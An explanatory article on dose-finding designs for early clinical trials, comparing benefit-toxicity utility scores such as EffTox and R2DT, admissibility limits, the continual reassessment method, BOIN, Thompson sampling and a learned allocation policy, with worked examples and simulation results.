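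Scoring each patient's outcome also uses information that is lost when benefits and toxicities are counted separately. Suppose one patient in a group of three benefits, another has a toxicity and the last has neither. Their utilities add up to 1.3. In another group of three, one patient has both benefit and toxicity and the other two have neither, for a total of 1.1. Each group had one benefit and one toxicity, but the first scores higher.

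### When the score is a simple subtraction

The score used earlier for the invented tablet, the chance of benefit minus *w* times the chance of toxicity, is a special case of the four-outcome formula. Mukherjee, Takeda and Wason (2026), in *Optimal Biological Dose Combination Finding*, use this score for trials that combine two drugs. They set *w* at 0.5, so one extra response offsets two extra toxicities. At that weight, dose B scores 0.425 and dose A scores 0.350. Dose A would score higher if *w* were above 0.8.

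Mukherjee and colleagues prove that picking the dose with the highest score is the same as minimising a *Bayes risk*, the average loss that investigators should expect given the data so far. In their proof, each patient who has a toxicity adds *w* to the loss, and each patient who benefits subtracts 1. The average loss per patient at a dose is then *w* × the chance of toxicity − the chance of benefit. This is the score with its sign reversed, so the dose with the lowest expected loss always has the highest expected score.

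The proof rests on several assumptions:

- Both outcomes are yes or no.
- The total loss is the sum of a part for toxicity and a part for benefit, so a toxicity costs the same whether or not the patient benefits.
- The choice is only among doses that have already passed separate limits on benefit and toxicity.
- Benefit and toxicity are independent at any given dose. The result would hold without this assumption, because the average of a sum depends only on the two separate rates.

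The assumption most open to dispute is additive loss, which means that toxicity takes away the same amount whether or not the patient benefits. In the running example, toxicity takes away 0.5 from a patient who benefits (from 1 to 0.5) but 0.3 from one who doesn't (from 0.3 to 0), so the proof doesn't apply to this example. Where the assumptions hold, the proof shows that the subtraction is a consistent way to pursue a stated goal. But it gives no reason to prefer *w* = 0.5 to *w* = 1, and those weights give opposite recommendations for doses A and B.

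### The myeloma trial that prompted a new design

In *Defining Utility as a Measure of Preference Under Uncertainty*, Hall, Wilson and colleagues (2025) describe trying to use EffTox while helping to plan a trial of four doses of a drug for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the plasma cells. The trial was for patients whose disease had come back or stopped responding. Benefit meant at least a partial response, and the investigators would record benefit and toxicity over two four-week cycles. The clinical team chose three equally desirable points: a 40% chance of benefit with no toxicity, a 60% chance of benefit with a 40% chance of toxicity, and certain benefit with a 50% chance of toxicity. They also set limits of at least a 50% chance of benefit and at most a 40% chance of toxicity.

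In simulated trials, the design tended to get stuck at low doses when the best dose was the highest or second highest. The statisticians then asked the clinicians to compare pairs of points on the same contour, within the limits. The clinicians should have been indifferent, but they strongly preferred the points with more benefit. The formula explains this preference, because on the contours through the clinicians' three points, a dose with 70% benefit and 30% toxicity scores the same as one with 100% benefit and 37.5% toxicity.

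Four-outcome utilities produced the opposite error. Hall and colleagues tried values of 0.5 for benefit with toxicity and 0.3 for neither, which a textbook on these designs recommends for many settings. Under these values, a dose with 60% benefit and 30% toxicity scores the same as one with 82% benefit and 60% toxicity. At high levels of toxicity, the clinicians strongly preferred the less toxic of the doses with equal scores.

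Hall and colleagues conclude that the clinicians' original answers may have been reasonable. The problem came from extrapolating from two or three answers to every possible combination of benefit and toxicity. Asking clinicians to compare combinations that the formula scores as equal is therefore an easy and useful test of any such design.

### Indifference to risk

Hall and colleagues also object to the way four-outcome utilities handle uncertainty. At any fixed rate of toxicity, the score rises in a straight line with the chance of benefit, whatever utilities the clinicians choose. A dose that is certain to benefit 75% of patients therefore scores the same as one that is equally likely to benefit 50% or 100%. In the journal version, Hall, Wilson and colleagues (2026) add that EffTox contours do not account for uncertainty at all, because they only rank doses.

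This indifference is correct for a single patient who cares only about her own result, because a coin toss between a 50% and a 100% chance of benefit gives her a 75% chance of benefit. But a dose recommendation applies to many patients at once. If the drug turns out to have the lower rate, half of them will not benefit, and the person responsible for the recommendation might reasonably accept a somewhat lower average rate to avoid that. Hall and colleagues therefore define their utilities on rates in the whole patient population. Their design uses the attitude to risk of whoever decides for that population, which an individual patient may not share.

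### Scoring gains and losses from a reference point

Their alternative, called R2DT, resembles prospect theory, a psychological theory in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point. For benefit, the reference is the rate that standard treatment achieves. For toxicity, it is a target rate of the kind used in older dose-finding trials. In their simulations the references are 50% and 35%. The values are

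gain = (distance on the better side of the reference)^0.7

loss = −2 × (distance on the worse side)^0.7,

which the statisticians then rescale to run from 0 to 1. The 2 makes losses count double. Raising the benefit rate from 40% to 50% adds 0.22 to the benefit score, while raising it from 50% to 60% adds only 0.11.

The power of 0.7 gives a certain benefit a higher score than an uncertain one with the same average. An even chance of 50% or 100% benefit is worth the same as a certain 69%, rather than the average of 75%. Suppose one dose has a benefit rate close to 50% after about 100 patients, while for another dose every rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible. Four-outcome utilities would treat the two doses as equal at the same toxicity, but R2DT gives the first a benefit score of 0.64 and the second 0.57.

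Below the reference, the same power has the reverse effect. A coin toss between 0% and 50% benefit is worth as much as a certain 31%, although its average is 25%. Hall and colleagues admit this may seem counter-intuitive. When two doses both look clearly worse than standard treatment, the one investigators know less about can score higher. This may help investigators learn, but it is a questionable way to protect the next participant.

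The last step combines the two scores. In the simulations the formula is

0.25 × benefit score + 0.15 × toxicity score + 0.6 × benefit score × toxicity score.

The toxicity score is higher when toxicity is lower, so the final term makes low toxicity worth more when the drug works. Dose A scores 0.51 and dose B scores 0.66. Ordinary four-outcome utilities with the same weights give A 0.45 and B 0.48. B scores higher either way, but the gap is much wider under R2DT because dose A does worse than standard treatment.

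### Asking for the numbers

Hall and colleagues set out the questions that a statistician would put to the decision-maker:

1. What proportion of patients benefit from standard treatment now?
2. What guaranteed rate of benefit would be as good as a coin toss between two rates above that reference? If the reference is 40% and the toss is between 40% and 60%, an answer of 50% gives a power of 1, meaning no aversion to risk. An answer of 45% gives a power of 0.5.
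3. What guaranteed rate would match a coin toss between two rates *below* the reference?
4. What guaranteed rate would match a toss with one rate on each side? This shows how much more losses count than gains.
5. What are the answers to the same four questions for toxicity, starting from its target rate?
6. Which two pairs of benefit-and-toxicity combinations are equally good? These set the weights in the final formula.
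7. If a dose achieved a benefit rate that was a real step forward, what is the most toxicity that would be acceptable? This sets the threshold for stopping the trial.

The statistician then checks the resulting function with further coin tosses and revises it if the answers conflict. The procedure needs at least eleven answers, compared with two for four-outcome utilities. To reduce bias, Hall and colleagues advise using rates that are fairly close together and familiar from practice. A toss between a perfect drug and a useless one would be a poor question, because clinicians rarely face that choice. Hall and colleagues report that one clinician has tried the procedure, understood it and finished in a reasonable time, but they give no results.

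Hall and colleagues describe the preferences only of clinicians, namely the myeloma team and the clinician who tried the procedure. They define the decision-maker as the individual or group responsible for agreeing on the utility function, which could include patients, but they do not report asking any. Clinicians have seen many patients go through each outcome, which helps them answer questions about rates, but they do not have to live with the toxicity. If clinicians value benefit with toxicity at 0.5 and patients value it at 0.2, a trial built on the clinicians' answer will recommend dose B to patients who would have chosen dose A. Any single set of numbers also ignores differences between patients, and accounting for those would require individual weights.

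### How the new score performed

Hall and colleagues compared R2DT with four-outcome utilities in ten invented scenarios, simulating 2,000 trials of each. Every trial tested four doses, from 20 to 50 mg/kg, in groups of three patients, up to 45 patients in total. Both designs used the same statistical model and required a benefit rate of at least 50% and a toxicity rate of at most 40%. The right dose was the one with the highest utility among those whose true rates met these limits.

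| Scenario | Right dose (mg/kg) | R2DT correct | Four-outcome correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit rises to 85%, little toxicity | 50 | 86% | 90% |
| Benefit rises to 55%, little toxicity | 50 | 63% | 65% |
| Benefit rises to 85%, toxicity to 35% | 40 | 55% | 29% |
| Benefit rises to 55%, toxicity to 35% | 40 | 28% | 21% |
| High benefit, toxicity 35% to 51% | 20 | 20% | 15% |
| Benefit flat near 60%, toxicity 26% to 48% | 20 | 31% | 39% |
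| Benefit levels off at 70%, toxicity rises to 35% | 40 | 47% | 28% |
| Benefit levels off at 70%, toxicity rises to 62% | 30 | 61% | 51% |
| Every dose too toxic | none | 53% | 53% |
| Every dose too weak | none | 46% | 45% |

On average, R2DT selects the correct dose 49% of the time and the four-outcome design 44%. The largest gap, in the third scenario, is less impressive than it looks. The four-outcome design usually selected 50 mg/kg there, but its utilities for 40 and 50 mg/kg were almost equal, at 0.65 and 0.64. Calling that selection a serious error therefore means preferring the new utility function to the old one.

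The seventh scenario gives R2DT stronger support. Both 40 and 50 mg/kg benefit 70% of patients, but toxicity is 23% at the lower dose and 35% at the higher. Nobody would want the higher dose, whatever their utilities. The four-outcome design recommended the higher dose in 59% of trials, while R2DT recommended it in 37%.

Changing the four-outcome utilities to 0.5 and 0.3, or using EffTox contours instead, made little difference to the comparison. Hall and colleagues call their results a proof of concept and want tests with other scenarios, sample sizes and numbers of doses. The simulations also use utilities that the statisticians specified for a fictitious trial. They show how well the design follows given preferences, but not whether the eleven questions would accurately capture a real person's preferences.

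### Limits outside the score or inside it

Most designs that score benefit against harm also apply *admissibility rules*, which remove any dose that is probably too weak or too toxic before the algorithm compares scores. Investigators set a minimum rate of benefit, a maximum rate of toxicity, and how much evidence they need to exclude a dose. In Matchpoint, the minimum benefit rate was 45% and the maximum toxicity rate was 40%. A dose remained eligible if it had more than a 3% chance of meeting the benefit limit and more than a 5% chance of meeting the toxicity limit, so a dose with a 94% chance of being too toxic could still be eligible.

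The thresholds are this generous for a practical reason. Brock and colleagues originally required a 5% chance for benefit as well, then worked out what would happen if the first three patients, who were to take the third of four doses, all had toxicities. The software would have moved down to the lowest dose, but it could not skip the untested second dose, whose 3.7% chance of meeting the benefit limit was too low. That left the third dose, whose 5.1% chance of meeting the toxicity limit was barely above the threshold. On a sizeable share of runs, small errors in the software's approximation pushed that chance below 5%, and the design advised stopping the trial after three patients. Three toxicities in three patients are alarming, but they are compatible with a true rate as low as 29%, and the lower doses had not been tried. Cutting the benefit threshold to 3% made the second dose eligible,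 so the trial could move down and continue.

Hall and colleagues want to replace these rules with a utility function that gives unacceptable doses low scores. A fixed cut-off can allow a dose with 39% toxicity and rule out one with 41%, although no patient could tell them apart. It also sets the same toxicity limit for a drug that helps half of patients and one that helps nearly all. In decision theory, a complete utility function should handle such trade-offs by itself, so needing extra rules suggests that the function is wrong.

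The argument for separate rules is that the utility function may be wrong. Sokolova and colleagues describe the rules as safety guardrails that apply regardless of a dose's utility. Mukherjee and colleagues keep them outside the score so that a very effective dose is not chosen if it is too toxic. The rules are also easier to set. The Matchpoint clinicians were comfortable naming a minimum benefit and a maximum toxicity, but clinicians would probably be less comfortable answering eleven questions about coin tosses.

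Hall and colleagues tested replacing the two limits with a single minimum utility, which the statisticians set. With a lenient minimum, R2DT could recommend a highly toxic dose if its benefit was also high. In the fifth scenario of the table, it recommended 50 mg/kg, with 51% toxicity, in 41% of trials, compared with 33% under separate limits. With a strict minimum, it stopped 81% of trials in which every dose was too toxic. But it also stopped 54% of trials in the eighth scenario, even though one dose, with 60% benefit and 35% toxicity, met both of the usual limits.

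Separate limits can also fail. In the ninth scenario, every dose exceeded the toxicity limit, yet both designs in the table recommended one in about 47% of trials because a few dozen patients were too few to rule out every dose. On balance, the case for keeping separate limits is stronger for now, because they protect patients when the utility function is wrong, and nobody has yet shown that clinicians or patients can specify that function accurately enough to make the limits unnecessary.

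A design can also use limits instead of a trade-off score. Alger and colleagues describe one that looks for the dose with the most benefit among those with acceptable toxicity. Nobody has to say what benefit with toxicity is worth, but somebody still has to choose the toxicity limit. The design selects dose A if the limit is 30% and dose B if it is 40%.

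## Choosing the dose for the next trial participant

A toxicity limit or a benefit-harm score defines the dose that investigators are looking for. Until they find it, they need a rule for choosing each participant's dose. The continual reassessment method fits a curve to all the results so far. BOIN, the Bayesian optimal interval design, compares the toxicity rate at the current dose with two thresholds set before the trial. Thompson sampling, a bandit algorithm, picks doses partly at random. In their basic forms, all three use only data on whether each participant had a dose-limiting toxicity, whereas EffTox also uses data on benefit.

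### The continual reassessment method

Wheeler, Mander and colleagues (2019), in *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method*, set out the steps of this design, which dates from 1990. Before the trial, clinicians guess the chance of toxicity at each dose. The statistician then picks a formula that can shift all these guesses up or down together. A common one is

chance of toxicity at dose *i* = *pᵢ*ᵃ,

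where *pᵢ* is the clinicians' guess and the exponent *a* is the only unknown. If *a* is 1, the guesses were right. An exponent below 1 makes every dose more toxic than the clinicians thought, and one above 1 makes every dose less toxic. Software usually works with a parameter *β*, where *a* = exp(*β*), because this keeps *a* positive.

Suppose there are six doses and the target is 30%. To keep the arithmetic short, let *a* be ½, 1 or 2, each equally likely at the start.

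| Chance of toxicity | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Dose 4 | Dose 5 | Dose 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If *a* = ½ | 24% | 35% | 45% | 55% | 63% | 71% |
| If *a* = 1 (the clinicians' guesses) | 6% | 12% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| If *a* = 2 | 0.4% | 1% | 4% | 9% | 16% | 25% |
| Average before the trial | 10% | 16% | 23% | 31% | 40% | 49% |
| Average after the first three participants | 14% | 21% | 29% | 39% | 48% | 56% |

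Before the trial, dose 4 is closest to the target. A cautious team might start one dose lower, and in this example the first three participants take dose 3. One of them has a toxicity. The update then goes as follows:

1. For each value of *a*, calculate the chance of exactly one toxicity in three, which is 3 × *p* × (1 − *p*)². For dose 3, this gives 0.410 if *a* is ½, 0.384 if it is 1 and 0.111 if it is 2.
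2. Multiply each result by the starting probability of one third, then divide by the total so that the three add up to 1. The new probabilities are 0.453, 0.425 and 0.122.
3. Use them to average the toxicity at each dose. For dose 3, this is 0.453 × 0.447 + 0.425 × 0.20 + 0.122 × 0.04 = 0.29.
4. Give the next three participants the dose whose average is closest to 30%, which is dose 3 again.

The estimate for dose 4 rose from 31% to 39% although nobody had taken it, because the same exponent is used to estimate the risk at every dose. If the next three participants take dose 3 without a toxicity, the same calculation lowers the estimate for dose 4 to 29%, and the trial moves up to dose 4. After the last results, the dose that would have come next becomes the recommended maximum tolerated dose. In a real trial *a* can take any positive value, so a computer calculates integrals instead of sums.

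Sharing information between doses in this way can lead the model to recommend reckless jumps in dose. If the first three participants had taken dose 1 without a toxicity, the same model would have recommended dose 5 next. Wheeler and colleagues describe a similar case in a leukaemia trial. The target toxicity rate was 33%, and the five doses ran from 0.5 to 6 mg/m² a day. After three participants had taken 0.5 mg without a toxicity, the model recommended 6 mg. The investigators were not comfortable with this and gave 3 mg instead. One of three participants had a toxicity at 3 mg, and the next group took 5 mg. The trial stopped after 18 participants, with 5 mg as the recommended dose. Of the 12 participants who had taken 5 mg, 4 had a toxicity. Many statisticians now add a rule against skipping untested doses.

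### BOIN

BOIN needs no curve. Ananthakrishnan, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An overview of the BOIN design and its current extensions*, explain that investigators choose a target rate φ, a lower rate φ₁ at which a dose is probably too weak, and a higher rate φ₂ at which it is too toxic. The defaults are φ₁ = 0.6φ and φ₂ = 1.4φ. Two boundaries follow:

escalate at or below log[(1 − φ₁) ÷ (1 − φ)] ÷ log[φ(1 − φ₁) ÷ (φ₁(1 − φ))]

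de-escalate above log[(1 − φ) ÷ (1 − φ₂)] ÷ log[φ₂(1 − φ) ÷ (φ(1 − φ₂))].

If the true rate is equally likely to be φ, φ₁ or φ₂, these boundaries minimise the chance of moving in the wrong direction. For a 30% target they are 23.6% and 35.9%. After three participants at a dose, the decisions are:

- no toxicities (0%): the next three take the next dose up;
- one toxicity (33%): the next three take the same dose;
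- two toxicities (67%): the next three take the next dose down.

If all three participants given a dose have toxicities, the dose also goes down, and a separate rule applies. If the probability that a dose's toxicity rate exceeds the target is above 95%, the trial drops that dose and every higher one. Assuming all toxicity rates are equally likely at the start, this probability is 99% after three toxicities in three participants and 92% after two in three.

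The boundaries apply to the toxicity rate among all participants who have taken the current dose. If one of the first three has a toxicity and none of the next three does, the rate is 1 in 6, or 17%, and the trial moves up to the next dose. Investigators can print every such decision in a table before the first participant enrols.

When the trial ends, the statistician smooths the observed toxicity rates so that they never fall as the dose rises. If 2 of 6 participants had toxicities at dose 2 but only 1 of 6 at dose 3, both doses get the pooled rate of 3 in 12, or 25%. The dose with the smoothed rate closest to the target becomes the maximum tolerated dose.

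### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling assigns each dose with a probability equal to the current probability that it is the best. In the simplest version, every toxicity rate from 0% to 100% is treated as equally likely for each dose at the start. After *x* toxicities among *n* participants given a dose, its toxicity rate follows a Beta(*x* + 1, *n* − *x* + 1) distribution, whose average is (*x* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). For the next participant, a computer draws one rate at random from each dose's distribution and assigns the dose whose draw is closest to the target.

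Suppose three participants have taken each of three doses, with 0, 1 and 2 toxicities, and the target toxicity rate is 30%. The algorithm's estimated rates average 20%, 40% and 60%, but it draws a random set of rates and assigns the dose whose drawn rate is closest to the target. If it draws 12%, 34% and 55%, the next participant takes dose 2. If it draws 5%, 52% and 31%, the next participant takes dose 3. Over many draws, it assigns dose 2 about 44% of the time, dose 1 about 40% and dose 3 about one time in six. BOIN would never give the next group dose 3 after two of the three participants who took it had toxicities.

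An untested dose is a bigger problem because its draw is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0% to 100%, so one draw in five lands within 10 points of the target. The simplest version can therefore give the highest dose to the second participant in a trial. Designs intended for patients add restrictions to prevent this, and algorithms with explicit safety constraints restrict the choice further.

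### What regret counts

Researchers judge bandit algorithms by their *regret*, the total expected reward lost by not choosing the best option every time. The invented cancer tablet's low, middle and high doses scored 0.25, 0.30 and 0.21 when one toxicity was weighted to cancel out one shrunken tumour. If 10 participants take the low dose, 15 the middle dose and 5 the high dose, the regret is 10 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.09 = 0.95, or about one tumour response. The lasting diarrhoea doesn't add to the regret because the score didn't include it.

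In a search for the maximum tolerated dose, regret can be measured by adding up how much further the toxicity rate of each participant's dose is from the target than the best dose's rate. Suppose three doses have true toxicity rates of 10%, 30% and 50%, and the target is 30%. Giving 15 participants the low dose produces a regret of 15 × 0.20 = 3, and so does giving 15 participants the high dose. Participants given the low dose would probably get less benefit, while about half of those given the high dose would have a severe side effect. Aziz and colleagues use a simpler measure, the number of participants who receive any dose other than the best one, which also treats the two errors alike. Regret is lowest when participants get the dose that scores highest on the objective, whether or not they would choose it themselves.

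### Treating participants well and finding the right dose

An algorithm that keeps regret low soon stops using doses that look bad, so it learns little about them, including whether they really are bad. Suppose 36 participants are split evenly between two doses, each with a toxicity rate near 30%. The standard error of the difference between the observed rates is 15 percentage points. If only 4 participants take the dose that looks worse and 32 take the other, fewer people are exposed to the dose that looks worse, but the standard error rises to 24 points, making the comparison much less reliable.

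Aziz and colleagues cite a proof that, in ordinary bandit problems, lower regret comes with a higher probability of naming the wrong option at the end. They expect a similar conflict in dose finding, although a precise theorem would matter only for trials much larger than investigators can run. *Towards Regulatory-Confirmed Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2025) notes that most bandit work on trials tries to maximise the benefit to enrolled patients. A standard randomised trial instead seeks the best treatment for the whole population, which makes it a pure-exploration bandit problem.

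Sequential halving, which Aziz and colleagues adapt, is a pure exploration algorithm, built only to identify the right dose. In each round, equal numbers of participants take each remaining dose, and the algorithm then drops the half of the doses furthest from the target. With six doses and 36 participants, two people take each dose in the first round, including the highest. The chance of choosing the wrong dose falls exponentially as the number of participants grows, but Aziz and colleagues call the method highly unethical unless investigators already know that none of the doses is too toxic.

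Wang and Love (2026), in *Bayesian Optimization for Dose Finding with Two Agents*, found the same kind of conflict in simulated trials of two-drug combinations for sleep apnoea. One allocation rule chose combinations whose toxicity was uncertain and close to the limit. The other chose the combination expected to improve the final selection most, judged by benefit among combinations that seemed safe enough. The first rule put 27% of participants on combinations above the toxicity limit, compared with 18% for the second, but its final selection was above the limit in only 12% of trials, compared with 19%. Wang and Love recommend reporting toxicity during allocation separately from toxicity at final selection, since a design can do well on one and badly on the other.

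### The case for Thompson sampling in 2021

The paper by Aziz and colleagues, which reached its final form in 2021, was the first to study Thompson sampling for dose finding, as far as its authors knew. They proved that with the simplest version, the expected number of participants on a wrong dose grows only with the logarithm of the trial's size. For a wrong dose with toxicity rate *q*, the main term is

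log(*n*) ÷ kl(*q*, *d*).

Here *n* is the number of participants, and *d* is either the best dose's toxicity rate or its mirror image across the target, whichever is closer to *q*. The function kl(*q*, *d*) = *q* log(*q* ÷ *d*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*) ÷ (1 − *d*)) measures how easy it is to distinguish the two rates from data. Aziz and colleagues also proved that a design that performs well for every set of toxicity rates cannot do better in the long run.

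The long-run guarantee is correct, but it puts no useful limit on what happens in a phase I trial, which enrolls too few participants. Suppose the best dose has a toxicity rate of 30%, exactly on target, and a wrong dose has a rate of 45%. Then kl is about 0.05, and the main term for a trial of 36 participants is about 72, twice the number enrolled. For 1,000 participants it is about 139.

Aziz and colleagues therefore also simulated 2,000 trials for each of nine sets of true toxicity rates. Each trial had six doses, a 30% toxicity target and 36 participants in groups of three. Most versions of Thompson sampling used a two-parameter curve shared by all the doses instead of modelling each dose separately. One version rejected draws that led too far from the dose chosen by the continual reassessment method, which Aziz and colleagues describe as greedy because it always uses the dose that currently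 looks best. Another allowed only doses that passed a safety check and did not skip an untested level. The results below are for true rates of 5%, 12%, 15%, 30%, 45% and 50%, so dose 4 is correct because its rate matches the target.

| Design | Trials recommending dose 4 | Participants given dose 4 | Participants given a higher dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3+3 | 28.6% | not reported | not reported |
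| Continual reassessment method | 53.9% | 29.9% | 28.6% |
| Thompson, separate doses | 20.2% | 17.6% | 29.2% |
| Thompson, shared curve | 47.2% | 20.3% | 33.2% |
| Thompson, close to the greedy choice | 51.5% | 30.2% | 26.0% |
| Thompson, safety check | 44.3% | 23.9% | 15.7% |

Treating the doses separately did little better than picking one of the six at random. The version with the safety check gave far fewer people too high a dose, but it was less accurate than the continual reassessment method here. Each of the two restrained versions recommended the right dose more often than the continual reassessment method in five of the nine scenarios. In two of its five, the version with the safety check was ahead by 0.1 percentage points, well within the error of 2,000 simulations. Aziz and colleagues conclude that their variants often outperform existing designs. This somewhat overstates the gains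 in accuracy, but the reduction in overdosing was consistent.

They also tested Thompson sampling on drugs whose benefit stops rising above some dose, using 60 participants and a 35% toxicity limit. The aim was to find the smallest dose with the greatest benefit within the limit. In one scenario, an existing design recommended a dose with 40% toxicity in 41% of trials, compared with 14% for Thompson sampling with the safety check. Thompson sampling with the check also recommended the correct dose more often, in 31% of trials compared with 26%. In another scenario, it recommended the correct dose less often than the existing design, in 38% of trials compared with 50%.

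### Newer comparisons

Kojima (2022), in *Application of Multi-Armed Bandits to Model-assisted designs for Dose-Finding Clinical Trials*, added Thompson sampling to BOIN and the similar keyboard design. In six scenarios with 36 participants, adding unmodified Thompson sampling never identified the correct dose more often than the original design. When the highest of six doses was correct, BOIN found it in 49% of trials and BOIN with Thompson sampling in 17%. Random draws based on only three or six results vary so much that the trial often returned to a low dose by chance. On average, only 2.3 participants received the highest dose, compared with 10.3 under BOIN. When Kojima kept each draw within 5 points of the observed rate, BOIN with Thompson sampling found the correct highest dose in 54% of trials. But this version did worse than BOIN when one of the three lowest doses was correct.

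In *Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation*, Yuan (2026) trained a neural network on simulated trials to decide whether to raise, hold or lower the dose. The simulated trials had 4 to 10 doses and six participants for each dose level. The reward was +1 for a correct final recommendation and −1 for a wrong one, minus 0.05 for every dose-limiting toxicity. Yuan then trained the network again without the toxicity penalty.

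| Design | Correct final decision | Toxicities per trial | Participants given a dose above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOIN | 58.8% | 8.2 | 28% |
| Continual reassessment method | 59.6% | 8.4 | 29% |
| Learned policy, with penalty | 56–57% | 6.5–7.0 | 18–19% |
| Learned policy, no penalty | 60–61% | 9.1–9.8 | 32–36% |

The ranges cover two training settings. With the penalty, the learned policy caused one to two fewer toxicities per trial but was two to four points less accurate. Without the penalty, the same network was about as accurate as the two older designs, or more accurate, but more harmful than either. Yuan does not claim the policy is better than existing designs.

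With a penalty of 0.05, turning a wrong recommendation into a right one gains 2 points, as much as avoiding 40 dose-limiting toxicities. A team that thought 40 was too many or too few would have to change the penalty, which would change the results. The rule for choosing among doses with the same smoothed toxicity rate at the end of a trial also mattered, though it is much less conspicuous. A new version of this rule accounted for most of a 10-point improvement in accuracy, which is more than the gap between any two designs in the table.

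### Several kinds of toxicity in one score

*Multiarmed Bandit Designs for Phase I Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* (Jin, Pang and Alemayehu, 2023) presents a bandit algorithm for trials in which several types of toxicity matter to different degrees. The algorithm combines the toxicities into one score and favours doses whose estimated score is close to a target, with a preference for doses that few participants have tried. In the paper's simulations, it did much better than the continual reassessment method and 3+3, and in most scenarios it also outperformed two other designs that use toxicity scores.

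The weights given to side effects affect which dose the design chooses. Suppose severe nerve damage counts as 1 and persistent diarrhoea as 0.2, and the target is an average score of 0.25 per participant. At dose 2, 8% of participants have nerve damage and 40% have diarrhoea, so the score is 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.16. At dose 3, the rates are 12% and 60%, so the score is 0.24, which is closer to the target. If diarrhoea counts as 0.5 instead, the scores become 0.28 and 0.42, and dose 2 is closer. Changing the weights also changes how much suffering an average score of 0.25 represents, so anyone who changes them should reconsider the target too.

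Ananthakrishnan and colleagues describe how teams set such weights for a version of BOIN that uses toxicity scores. Clinicians and biostatisticians agree on the weights and the target together, which takes considerable time. The researchers do not mention patients, though a patient who has lived with persistent diarrhoea can judge better than a statistician whether its weight should be 0.2 or 0.5.

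Another version of BOIN avoids the exchange rate by giving each type of toxicity its own limit. The dose goes up only if both toxicity rates are low enough, and goes down if either is too high.

### What a 25% or 30% target decides

*Improving Maximum Tolerated Dose Selection in Model-Assisted Designs for Phase I Trials* (2025) gives about 30% as the conventional target. According to Wheeler and colleagues, most targets lie between 20% and 35%, and investigators choose them by considering the disease, the other treatments available, the patients' general health and the side effects that count as dose-limiting. They draw on clinical expertise, earlier studies and a statistician's guidance.

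The choice of target can change the next dose. With a 25% target, BOIN's boundaries are 19.7% and 29.8%, so it lowers the dose after one toxicity in three participants, whereas with a 30% target it keeps the dose the same. In the worked example of the continual reassessment method, one toxicity in three at dose 3 produced estimates of 21% for dose 2 and 29% for dose 3. The method selects dose 3 with a 30% target but dose 2 with a 25% target, though only narrowly, because the estimate for dose 2 is 4.0 percentage points from the target and the estimate for dose 3 is 4.2.

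It can also change the final recommendation. Suppose a trial ends with these results:

| | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Dose 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicities / participants | 0/3 | 3/15 | 4/12 | 2/3 |
| Observed rate | 0% | 20% | 33% | 67% |
| Distance from a 25% target | 25 points | 5 points | 8 points | 42 points |
| Distance from a 30% target | 30 points | 10 points | 3 points | 37 points |

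The algorithm recommends dose 2 with a 25% target and dose 3 with a 30% target. If the observed rates are accurate, dose 3 will cause 13 more dose-limiting toxicities per 100 future patients than dose 2. Choosing dose 3 makes sense only if its extra benefit justifies those toxicities, and these data don't measure benefit. Whoever set the target at 30% made that judgment before the trial began. A patient with no other treatment left might agree, but one who hopes to keep working through a year of treatment might not.

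Deciding what counts as a dose-limiting toxicity involves the same kind of judgement. Wheeler and colleagues describe a trial of the drug rViscumin with a 20% target. The eleventh participant developed severe weakness at 4,000 ng/kg, the first toxicity in the trial, and the model then recommended a lower dose. After a second toxicity, in participant 26, the safety committee reviewed the first one and decided not to count it because it had gone away the same day. The estimated risk of toxicity fell, and the next participant took 5,600 ng/kg, which became the recommended dose.

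### Late toxicities, small samples and wrong curves

Before a trial, statisticians simulate its design thousands of times under different assumptions about the drug. They use the results to estimate the design's *operating characteristics*, such as how often it recommends the right dose and how many participants it overdoses. Wheeler and colleagues advise testing a scenario in which each dose in turn is correct, and others in which every dose is too toxic or every dose is too low. Simulations can reveal a design's weaknesses only if they include the conditions that cause them.

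Simulations can easily leave out late toxicities. Suppose a dose causes a toxicity in 40% of participants, but half of these toxicities occur after the observation window has closed. The investigators see a rate of 20%. The chance that a group of three shows no toxicity, which leads BOIN to raise the dose, is then 51% instead of 22%. A simulation that leaves out the delay would make the design look safe, while one that includes it would show more overdosed participants and more recommendations of doses that are too high.

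Extending the window solves this but lengthens the trial. If each group is observed for the full window before the next starts, twelve groups of three take at least 336 days with a 28-day window and 1,008 days with a 12-week window. A version called TITE-BOIN shortens the wait by using data from participants who are still under observation. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give an example with a 20% target toxicity rate, in which nine participants have taken a dose, one has had a toxicity and three are still under observation. The trial can move to a higher dose once those three have a combined follow-up of 0.77 of a window, or about 22 days if the window is 28 days. Enrolment pauses if more than half of the results at a dose are pending.

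Small samples limit every design. *Learning the Maximum Tolerated Dose for Continuous Toxicity via Monotone Bayesian Trees* (Lee, 2026) puts the usual size of a phase I cancer trial at roughly 30 to 50 patients. In the leukaemia trial, 12 patients took the recommended dose and 4 had a toxicity, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate still runs from 10% to 65%. Because of this uncertainty, good designs in the comparisons above find the right dose only about half to two-thirds of the time, and planners can base the sample size on a target average of 50% correct selections.

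Groups of three also make the decisions coarse. If a dose's true toxicity rate is exactly 25%, BOIN with a 25% target should ideally stay at that dose. But after the first three participants, it moves up 42% of the time and down 58% of the time. It never stays, because no possible result falls between the boundaries. With a 30% target and a dose whose true toxicity rate is exactly 30%, it stays 44% of the time.

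A wrong curve does most of its harm while the trial is increasing the dose. In the earlier example with six doses and the clinicians' guesses, toxicity might really jump from 10% at dose 3 to 60% at dose 4. If the continual reassessment method had estimated the rate at dose 3 exactly, the exponent would be 1.43, and the curve would predict 18% at dose 4 and 27% at dose 5. The trial would move up, and on average about two of the next three participants would have a toxicity. Their results would then help correct the estimates. This fits Wheeler and colleagues' conclusion that a one-parameter curve gives a reliable estimate near the maximum tolerated dose even when it is wrong elsewhere. Simulations may therefore show a good final recommendation even when too many participants have toxicities along the way.

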